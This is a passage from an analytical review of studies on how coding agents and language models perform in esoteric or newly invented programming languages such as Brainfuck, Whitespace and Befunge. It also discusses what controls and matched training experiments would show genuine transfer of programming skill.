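In a recorded session with slightly looser rules, Opus's first library stored each number in a single cell, and the program for adding integers passed only two of the six tests. Opus worked out that large totals overflowed the cell and that negative numbers had no sign. It rewrote the library to store each number as a series of decimal digits, with a separate cell for the sign. Later in the session, it calculated a least common multiple by combining its methods for multiplying and for finding a greatest common divisor. GPT-5.4 built a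 similar library.

This is close to writing a small compiler, a program that translates one language into another. The agent still has to understand Brainfuck, because a function that copies a cell works only if its loop is right. But it only has to write that loop correctly once, instead of hundreds of times.

### Banning the generator

To find out how much the method mattered, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. In other runs, they allowed generators but chose the language the agent had to write them in. The numbers are problems solved out of 80.

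| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | GPT-5.4 xhigh | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 29 | 27 |
| With a Python generator | 79 | 64 |
| With a JavaScript generator | 77 | 63 |
| With a Rust generator | 79 | 55 |

The generator clearly helps, and it does not have to be in Python. Opus did worse with Rust, so the language may matter for some agents. Models know all three languages well, and it would be interesting to see whether an agent could also use a generator written in a scarce language.

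The results under the ban probably overstate how much the generator helped. To enforce the ban, the researchers removed the shell and anything else that could run a generator. An agent without a shell also cannot use a short Python script to check its arithmetic or trace which cell a program is on. The agents normally started the interpreter from the shell too, so testing may have become harder. A cleaner experiment would let the agent run any script but reject Brainfuck that a script had produced. Enforcing that would mean checking the logs, because a finished program does not show how the agent wrote it.

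Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems, compared with 5 in EsoLang-Bench. The agent had a different reference card, a folder of earlier work and more chances to revise. The two studies don't show how much each difference contributed, and it is also unclear which model produced the earlier score.

### Giving weaker agents the method

Weaker agents might fail because they do not think of writing a generator, or because they cannot build one that works. The researchers tested this by giving three of them written advice based on Opus's work. The advice tells the agent to use Python as a compiler, build reusable functions, store numbers as decimal digits and test thoroughly. In a further condition, the agents got the advice and a small library of code. These are the problems solved out of 80:

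| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made almost no difference, but the library made a very large difference for two of the three agents. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra conclude that these two had trouble building the code rather than thinking of the idea. The Brainfuck results fit this conclusion well.

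The library contained no solutions to the test problems, but the Brainfuck version had functions for decimal arithmetic and for printing numbers. Sharma and Chopra had found that reading and printing decimal numbers caused most of the Brainfuck failures in the easiest group, so the library solved a difficulty that many of the problems share. That shared difficulty may also explain why the six agents' scores are so far apart, because an agent that is only modestly more capable can solve dozens more problems once it gets past that obstacle.

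Functions for generating code can't explain the Befunge-98 result, because that library had none. It contained only a simulator of the language, which Opus had written in Python. The agents could already run Befunge-98 programs as often as they liked, yet with the library GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 15 problems to 64. The model may have learned the rules more precisely from the simulator's source code than from the reference card. It may also have changed the simulator to show each step of a program.

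Running the interpreter more often did not make up for the lack of a working method. The researchers limited agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 runs per problem and compared the results with unlimited runs. Opus improved in both languages as the limit rose, and Sonnet improved in Befunge-98. Haiku solved very few problems however many runs it had. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used, so it did not succeed by writing more.

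### Why Whitespace went from 0% to 100%

Whitespace shows the largest change between the two studies. In EsoLang-Bench, no model solved any of the Whitespace problems, even with eight attempts. In the agent study, three agents solved all 80, including GPT-5.4, which had scored 0% before.

A Whitespace program is invisible, so people usually write it with the letters S, T and L for space, tab and line break. To put 5 on the stack, a program needs SSSTSTL. The first two letters are the command, the third is a plus sign, TST is 5 in binary and L marks the end of the number. The language is otherwise fairly conventional. It has commands for adding, multiplying, reading a number and printing one, so the problem that most models couldn't overcome in Brainfuck hardly arises.

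A generator would make Whitespace easy, because the agent could write S, T and L in a Python program and have Python replace them with spaces, tabs and linefeeds. Accounts conflict on whether the agents did this. An appendix to the agent study reports that Opus wrote an 84-line generator before the first problem and used it from the start. It adds that Whitespace programs must come from a generator, because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt them. But the main text describes the programs as often short enough to write directly, and the study's website reports that the agents solved Whitespace without a generator and that the ban barely affected their scores.

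If the ban worked as described, GPT-5.4 can write Whitespace directly. A lack of training data then can't by itself explain the earlier 0%, because Whitespace was just as scarce in both studies.

Another possible cause is tokenisation. In the March version, Sharma and Chopra thought it might remove or alter spaces and tabs. In an appendix to the revised paper, they report that current tokenisers have separate tokens for a space, a tab and a line break, and that a correct Whitespace program passes through them unchanged, so the models could in principle produce the right characters. A long run of nearly identical tokens may still be hard for a model to get right, but direct success in the second study would mean that this difficulty can be overcome.

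The appendix attributes the failures in Whitespace to scarcity and the models' tendency to add visible text. Even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks, the models wrapped their programs in formatting marks or began with a sentence in English. The appendix says the interpreter rejects visible characters, but the paper's description of the language says it ignores them. The program would probably fail either way, because the spaces and line breaks in an English sentence are themselves Whitespace commands.

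This habit is a plausible reason for the 0%. In the first study, the model's chat reply was the program, whereas a coding agent saves its program in a file and can put its comments elsewhere. The solved examples for Whitespace support this explanation. They included complete programs for three of the test problems, but the models still solved none. If those examples were in the prompt when the same problems came up, the models failed even to copy a working program into a reply.

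A fault in the test software could have the same effect. Programs that process chat replies often delete blank characters at the beginning and end, which would erase a Whitespace program. Neither the tokeniser check nor running a reference solution in the interpreter would reveal this fault, but the researchers could easily check for it by feeding a correct program through the whole system as if a model had sent it.

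More feedback may also have helped, although five revisions with feedback had produced no successes. To separate the remaining explanations, a researcher could repeat the original test with the model answering in the letters S, T and L, which software would then convert to spaces, tabs and line feeds. A high score would mean that the model knew how to program in Whitespace but had failed to output the characters correctly. If it still scored close to zero, the extra runs and revisions would be the more likely reason for the agents' success.

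The Shakespeare result needs a similar check, because GPT-5.4's score in that language rose from 2.5% to 100%. EsoLang-Bench prints a reference program containing the line "You are 72", but the reference card in the agent study gives the same line as an example of invalid code. The two studies may have used different versions of the interpreter, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. A model that followed an incorrect description would produce invalid programs however well it reasoned.

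### The planned refresh

Sharma and Chopra expect their test to become less reliable as models improve, and their revised paper includes a schedule for refreshing it. The first refresh was due on 1 November 2026, with another every six months. Each is to add at least 40 new private problems and may add a language. They plan to retest every model on the public and private problems together and publish only overall scores and error types, so that nobody can tell which private problems a model solved. As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether the first refresh had happened.

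New problems would prevent models from relying on published solutions, but they would not make the languages less familiar. The researchers' candidate languages (Malbolge, INTERCAL and Piet) are all public. Sharma and Chopra also mention a changing private set of little-known or newly created languages. A newly created language would be the better test because it could be strictly held out. The refresh plan does not settle how much freedom an agent should have. GPT-5.4 already solves 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems, so that choice may affect the scores more than new problems do.

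### What the test measures when a generator is allowed

An agent that builds a working Brainfuck generator has learned what the eight commands do and how to combine them. It has also found a way around the language's worst feature, as human programmers do when they write compilers, and debugged the generator using the interpreter's output. These skills are relevant to a company that wants working programs in its own private language and does not care whether the agent writes them directly.

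The 79 successes are weaker evidence that the agent can reason in the new language. Once the library works, the agent can solve most later problems by writing Python, so the successes are not 79 separate demonstrations of skill in Brainfuck. Starting every problem with an empty folder would show whether the agent can build what it needs each time. Counting how many problems required a new Brainfuck operation and how many only rearranged existing ones would also help.

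The ban does not isolate skill in the language either, because writing thousands of symbols by hand tests careful bookkeeping as much as knowledge of the rules. The Python version of the same problem requires very little bookkeeping. A researcher who wants to study how well a model writes code directly would do better to choose a language in which good solutions are short.

The effect of tools also depends on how far the new language is from known ones. An agent could generate programs in a renamed version of Python from a list of word substitutions, but for Brainfuck it has to build the numbers and operations that the language lacks. Researchers should therefore specify whether the model may run its programs, run other scripts, keep files between problems and submit generated code. Testing the same model while adding these permissions one at a time would show which ones raised its score.

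## What a positive result would establish

A high score in a held-out language could support several conclusions, listed below from weakest to strongest. Each conclusion has a rival explanation that would produce the same score, and each needs a different control.

| Claim | Main rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model can follow this language's written rules | It applies a known language's rules, which usually give the same answer | Remove the rules from the prompt, or change a rule so that the answers differ |
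| It can express a known algorithm in new notation | It copies programs from the prompt or remembers them from training | A script that copies and edits the prompt's examples, and a newly invented language |
| It can reason with unfamiliar semantics | Only the symbols are new, and their meanings are familiar | The same programs under two manuals that give them different meanings |
| Its programming skill does not depend on any particular language | The new language resembles one it knows, such as Python | Several very different languages, and models trained without Python |
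| It reasons generally | Its skill is confined to programming | New systems of rules outside programming |

### How much a success counts

A success is evidence of transfer only to the extent that it would be unlikely under the rival explanation. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(result if skill transfers) / P(result if the rival is true)

P stands for probability. The odds of transfer after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, however high the score.

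Suppose a model solves more than half of the problems in a scarce language. It may have transferred skills from other languages, or it may remember this one from public code. If a researcher initially considers these explanations equally likely, and estimates that the result had an 80% chance under transfer and a 60% chance under memory, then the result is only about 1.3 times as likely under transfer. The probability of transfer therefore rises from 50% to 57%.

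As a control, the researcher invents a language of similar difficulty, where memory of the scarce language doesn't help. The researcher gives a model that succeeded in the scarce language a 70% chance of succeeding in the invented one if its skill transfers, and a 5% chance if it relies on memory. All of these probabilities are made up.

| Result | Chance under transfer | Chance under memory | Likelihood ratio | Probability of transfer |
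|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the scarce language, no control | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Success in both languages | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 18.7 | 95% |
| Success in the scarce language only | 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.42 | 30% |

The control addresses only one alternative explanation. A model that copied solutions from the prompt might succeed in both languages, and the 95% figure does not account for this. Adding more problems in the scarce language would not help much either. If the model has seen the language, its chances improve on every problem at once, so 300 successes are not 300 independent pieces of evidence.

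### Following the written rules

A high score can mean little without a control, as the experiments with altered C programs show. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested models without giving them any rules. When the code kept its usual C meaning, GPT-5-mini predicted the final values of short programs correctly 100% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 93% of the time. Both already knew C, so their near-perfect scores with the rules in the prompt are almost no evidence that the models used those rules.

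Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 97% to 98% with swapped operators is much better evidence, because a model that ignored the rules would be very unlikely to score that high.

Even then, a correct answer does not show that the model applied the rules one at a time. Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked for the full sequence of rules and intermediate values. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole sequence right for only 25% to 35% of the short programs, depending on the notation and the meanings used. Some of its mistakes may have been clerical, like one that Marinov and colleagues describe, in which a model correctly recognised a remainder by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. The safest conclusion from a high score is that the model gets the answers the rules require, whether or not it applies the rules to reach them.

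### Expressing a known algorithm in new notation

This claim assumes that a model can separate what a program does from the language it is written in. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, looked for that separation inside several open models.

Researchers recorded a model's internal state after it had read a request for a program. To turn a request for the sum of a number's digits into a request for their product, they subtracted the state for the sum request from the state for the product request in other languages. They then added that difference to the state for the sum request in the language they had left out. The model often went on to write the product program in that language. Changing the language while keeping the function also worked, as did adding both changes to a prompt that specified neither. They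 found no such effect in Pythia, an older model with little training on code that they used for comparison.

This is good evidence that function and language are partly separate in these models. The separation is not complete, though. When Christensen and colleagues used a change calculated from Haskell to make a Java program iterative, the model wrote valid Java, but in a Haskell-like style that it didn't use when asked for iteration directly.

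They also fine-tuned models on an invented algorithm, "vantril", in Python alone, and the models could then write it in some other languages. Because the algorithm was invented, the models could not have seen it in those languages during pretraining, but they had almost certainly learned the languages themselves. A held-out-language test usually involves familiar algorithms in a new language. The experiment therefore makes transfer to a new language more plausible but does not test it.

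### Reasoning with unfamiliar semantics

A programming language can look strange and still work exactly like Python, so to show that a model can reason with new meanings, the researcher has to change what the language's constructs mean and keep everything else the same.

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) used this control to determine what a language model's internal state represented. The researchers trained the language model on programs that steer a robot, then trained a probe, a small separate model, to work out the robot's situation from the language model's internal state. The probe succeeded either because the language model kept track of what the program did, or because the language model stored only a list of commands and the probe had learned to interpret them.

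The researchers redefined the commands, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example, and used the probe to look for the robot's situation under the new definitions. If the probe had been doing the interpreting, it should have done about as well with the new definitions as with the old. It did significantly worse, so they rejected the idea that the model stored only a list.

A held-out-language test could use the same principle. The researcher writes two manuals that give the same symbols different meanings, and picks programs whose output depends on which manual applies. The model predicts each program's output once with each manual. If it ignores the manuals and gives the same answer both times, it can be right at most once per program, so it cannot score above 50%. A score of 90% would rule out the possibility that the model ignored the manuals, and the researcher would not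 need to estimate how familiar the symbols are.

### Skill that does not depend on any particular language

Success in one new language is weak evidence for this claim, because the model may be relying on a similar language it knows. PyLang, for instance, looks like C or JavaScript.

Results from familiar languages are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) trained models on seven programming languages, with Python programs matched to equivalents in the other six. The models got better at translating between languages that were never matched with each other, such as Java and Go. They may have learned something common to all the languages, or Python may have served as a bridge between them. Similar internal representations would not settle the question. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* cautions that they don't establish that a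 model goes through a particular language when it writes code.

A more direct test would be to train several models, each without one of the major languages, and teach them all the same new language. If programming skill does not depend on Python, the model trained without Python should learn the new language about as well as the others. The test should also be repeated with several kinds of new language.

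*Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) varied the number of training languages, but its models predicted numerical properties of programs rather than writing them. The models were trained on one, two, four or six languages, with the same total number of examples each time. Adding languages brought no clear improvement in unseen ones such as D and Fortran, and sometimes made the predictions worse. But the models were built on an encoder that already represented different programming languages well, so the test languages were unseen only in the later training. Predicting a numerical property of a program also depends much less on knowing the language's exact rules than writing a program does.

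### General reasoning

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, used esoteric languages to argue that models do not reason generally. They gave six models simple tasks in Brainfuck and Befunge, and each prompt included the full rules of the language and explained examples. Some of the results are below, as percentages, with printing scores for prompts with ten examples.

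| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: print two letters | 13 | 10 | 2 | 65 |
| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 0 | 0 | 9 | 95 |
| Brainfuck: sort five items | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Befunge: print two letters | 100 | 93 | 94 | 93 |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Befunge: factorial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues conclude that these models' reasoning is tied to the forms in which they learned it. They blame pretraining, in which a model can predict the next word from surface patterns without learning the method that produced the text. They propose using rewards from the start to train models to reason, and keeping knowledge in a separate memory.

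The difficulty of Brainfuck explains some of these failures but not all. Printing "h" requires the number 104, which takes a long row of plus signs or a carefully built loop. But copying five characters takes only ten symbols, a comma and a full stop repeated five times, and GPT-4o never managed it. This failure is striking because the model had been given the rules, and it is the paper's best support for Han and colleagues' view.

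Han and colleagues' broader conclusion is less secure. The languages were scarce in training but not absent, each had only three tasks, and there was no restricted control. The result for o1 also complicates the case against pretraining, because o1 had ordinary pretraining before its developer trained it to reason with rewards. The researchers acknowledge that this later training probably helped.

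Yang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about models with similar training. The newest models they tested, including o3-mini, predicted the output of unfamiliar Python programs almost perfectly. To check whether the altered programs were just as familiar to the models as the originals, the researchers showed a model both versions of a program together, without saying which was the original, and asked it to choose the one it was more confident about.

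With common list functions, o3-mini chose the original over the altered version 97% of the time. With randomly generated programs, it chose the original only 51% of the time, as expected if neither version was familiar. It could apparently tell which common functions were typical, but it still predicted the output of the altered versions correctly 99.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the model did not need a program to be familiar to predict its output.

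The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the models trained with rewards to reason did much better than the others. Han and colleagues asked models to write programs in a scarce language, while Yang and colleagues asked them to make predictions about Python programs, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. All of these models are now old. GPT-5.4 has since solved 29 of 80 harder Brainfuck problems without a generator, so it is no longer plausible that the best models have a fixed inability to work outside familiar syntax.

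Neither kind of result could show by itself that a model can reason generally. Programming relies on exact rules and step-by-step execution, which models are trained on extensively. To support the claim of general reasoning, a researcher would have to test the same model on new rules in other areas, such as an invented board game or a fictional tax code. If it did well in new programming languages and badly in those areas, the better conclusion would be that its skill is specific to programming.

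### Why a failure shows less than a success

A positive result would show that a model can write working programs in a language without first training on it. One clear example is enough to establish this, and the PyLang experiment appears to provide one, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 16.5% of the problems with only the interpreter to learn from.

A counterexample requires a language that was absent from every stage of the model's training. Success in Go, PHP and Ruby, the target languages of *Parallel-SFT*, would not be a counterexample, because those languages were absent only from the supervised fine-tuning.

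The refuted claim is also quite narrow. Training on the language may still help a great deal, and training on similar languages may still be necessary. The results for talkie, which had seen almost no code and could do little more than edit the examples it was given, are compatible with that.

A failure does not prove that the model cannot generalise to a new language, because the model may lack a good manual, or the language may require hundreds of symbols where Python needs one line. In Whitespace, GPT-5.4 went from solving none of the problems to solving all of them when it got an agent's tools.

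In the earlier example, success in the invented language multiplied the odds of transfer by 14 (0.70 / 0.05), while failure divided them by only about 3 (0.95 / 0.30). Failure counted for less because a model with transferable skill still had a 30% chance of failing for some other reason.

Researchers can make failures more informative by ruling out those other reasons in advance. They can quiz the model on the rules, check that it can produce output in the right format, and give it the same problems in a restricted control. If these steps raised a skilled model's chance of success from 70% to 95%, a failure would divide the odds by 19 instead of 3, making it strong evidence against transfer, at least to that language.

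### A model or a model with tools

A coding agent's success is the combined result of the model, its tools, the documentation and the interpreter. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* says that its agent lets models "master a language", but it also acknowledges that the agent depends on well-structured documentation and informative feedback, and that the researchers tested only one language. The results support the claim that this agent learned Cangjie with those resources, but they do not show that the model could write Cangjie from the manual alone.

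*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* is more careful, describing its scores as informative about "within-session adaptation to an unfamiliar executable interface". That description still applies if an agent does most of its work in Python.

GPT-5.4's score measures the model together with its tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a shell and an interpreter but solved very few of the Brainfuck problems, so the difference between their scores is still evidence about the models.

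### A new member of a familiar family

An invented language may not be very new to the model. If it has variables, loops and curly braces, it resembles many languages the model already knows. An unusual model from October 2026 helps clarify whether such a language is "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a small model (300 million parameters) entirely on synthetic sequences, each generated by a different random system. Each system had 8 to 32 connected nodes whose values changed over time, and it produced one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at each step. The model never saw the same system twice, so it could predict the next byte only by working out the pattern from the preceding ones. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich call each system a "language", although it has no words or meanings.

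The researchers then tested the model on real text without any further training, though it had never seen English or source code. They measured its prediction error in bits per byte, where random guessing scores 8 and perfect prediction scores 0. On Wikipedia articles in six languages, the error fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte after a million bytes. On source code it averaged 1.54, compared with 2.40 for the common compression program gzip.

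The synthetic systems could in principle produce any text, including a Python manual, because they include random noise that gives every byte some chance of coming next at every step. If everything they could produce counts as part of the training distribution, nothing is outside it. The term then becomes useless, even for a result like this one, which at first sight is a remarkable success on data unlike anything in training. The same problem arises with *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), which generates training data with programs in a language like Brainfuck, because such programs can in principle carry out any process that a computer can.

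It makes more sense to ask how probable the new language is under the family. An ideal predictor considers every possible language and weights each by its probability. If the true language has weight w, the predictor's total extra cost from not knowing it in advance is at most

log₂(1/w) bits

For a language with a weight of 1 in 1,024, the limit is only 10 bits over the whole text. For a language with a weight of 1 in 2 to the power of a million, it is a million bits, or 125,000 bytes, so the predictor might need a very long text to learn the language. A real model only approximates this ideal, but the formula explains how a language can belong to the family and still be practically impossible to learn from a prompt.

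A short computer program can calculate the binary digits of π, but after a million of them, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model still predicted the next one no better than chance. It did far better on some other sequences with simple rules.

The family of synthetic languages may also not have been fully independent of the test. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich say they chose their training data settings based on how well the model transferred to natural language, so real languages influenced the choice of synthetic ones, even though the model's weights contain no English. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's advice to limit and disclose any use of the test domain applies here too.

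A new programming language from a familiar family is strictly held out but only slightly out of distribution. Success with it shows that the model can learn a new language of a known type, which is useful and may be all that a company needs. To support the claim that programming skill does not depend on any particular language, the test must use a type of language that is rare or absent in training. The amount of instruction a Python programmer would need roughly indicates how new a language is, but not how hard it is. For example, ThonPy counts from 1 and can be explained in one sentence, yet GPT-4 failed more than half of the problems where that rule mattered.

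### Training matched models on different amounts of the language

Controls on a finished model can make rival explanations unlikely, but the researcher still has to guess what was in its training data. A more direct method is to train several models that differ only in how much of an invented language their training data contains. Researchers have used this method for other purposes, but no published study appears to have used it with a programming language.

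The closest example is *Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation. The researchers trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English text. The standard model in each pair was trained only on that text, while the other model's training data also included book passages, biographies and test questions, each inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The researchers chose the number of insertions for each item at random, so differences in difficulty between items should average out. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

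For a programming language, the doses should consist of different programs, because 256 copies of one program mostly teach the model that program. A researcher could also assign doses at random, as in *Hubble*, by inventing 30 languages and randomly assigning five to each dose. One training run would then provide results for all six doses. Training on one language might improve the model's performance on another, so the researcher would also need a model that had seen none of them, like the standard models in *Hubble*.

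Varying the dose of the new language measures the effect of exposure to it. To measure transfer, the researcher also has to vary the other programming languages in the training data. These invented scores are for four models that all receive the same manual:

| Other training data | No programs in the new language | 10,000 programs in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| Prose only | 2% | 30% |
| Prose and known programming languages | 40% | 70% |

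The model trained on other languages but not the new one scores 40%, compared with 2% for the model trained on no code at all. Training on other languages therefore added 38 percentage points, which is transfer in the strict sense. Exposure to 10,000 programs in the new language added another 30 points. If the model trained only on other languages had scored 4% instead of 40%, nearly all of the skill would have had to come from exposure to the new language.

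The comparison depends on what replaces the code in the prose-only models. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) used two versions of this kind of design. One kept the total amount of training text constant, so more code meant less prose. The other kept the amount of prose constant and added code to it. The first version could understate the benefit of code because the model sees less prose, and the second could overstate it because the model gets more training. If both versions showed a large transfer effect, neither problem could easily explain it.

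The researcher should also test a wide range of doses. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), small models trained on a mixture of ordinary text and an artificial comparison task learned the correct method only when the task made up a large enough share of the data. A researcher who tested only doses below such a threshold might wrongly conclude that exposure has no effect.

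Two separately trained models will also differ somewhat by chance. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reanalysed one pair of *Hubble* models and found that their scores differed by about 2 percentage points even on questions that neither had seen. It subtracted this difference before estimating the effect of each dose. Training several pairs would give a better estimate of how large such differences usually are.

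Cost is the main obstacle, because each model needs its own training run. It would be cheaper to continue training an existing open model with different doses. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) did this with five matched pairs to measure the effect of seeing test questions. The original model might already have seen some of the questions, so the researchers limited their claim to the effect of additional exposure. A newly invented programming language would avoid this problem, because the model could not have seen it before. But the model would already know Python and many other languages, and the cheaper design could not measure how much they contributed.

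Studies of human language suggest the result could depend on how the researcher withholds the evidence. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on text from which researchers had removed a sentence construction. The models still judged sentences with that construction fairly well, apparently by generalising from related ones. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a study in which researchers instead added invented words to the training text. The models learned from direct examples of how a word behaved but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

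An invented programming language is more like the invented words, because the model starts with no examples of it. Removing an existing language such as Ruby from the training data would still leave traces of it in other files, as well as languages that borrowed from it. Running both experiments would show how much these remnants contribute to the result.
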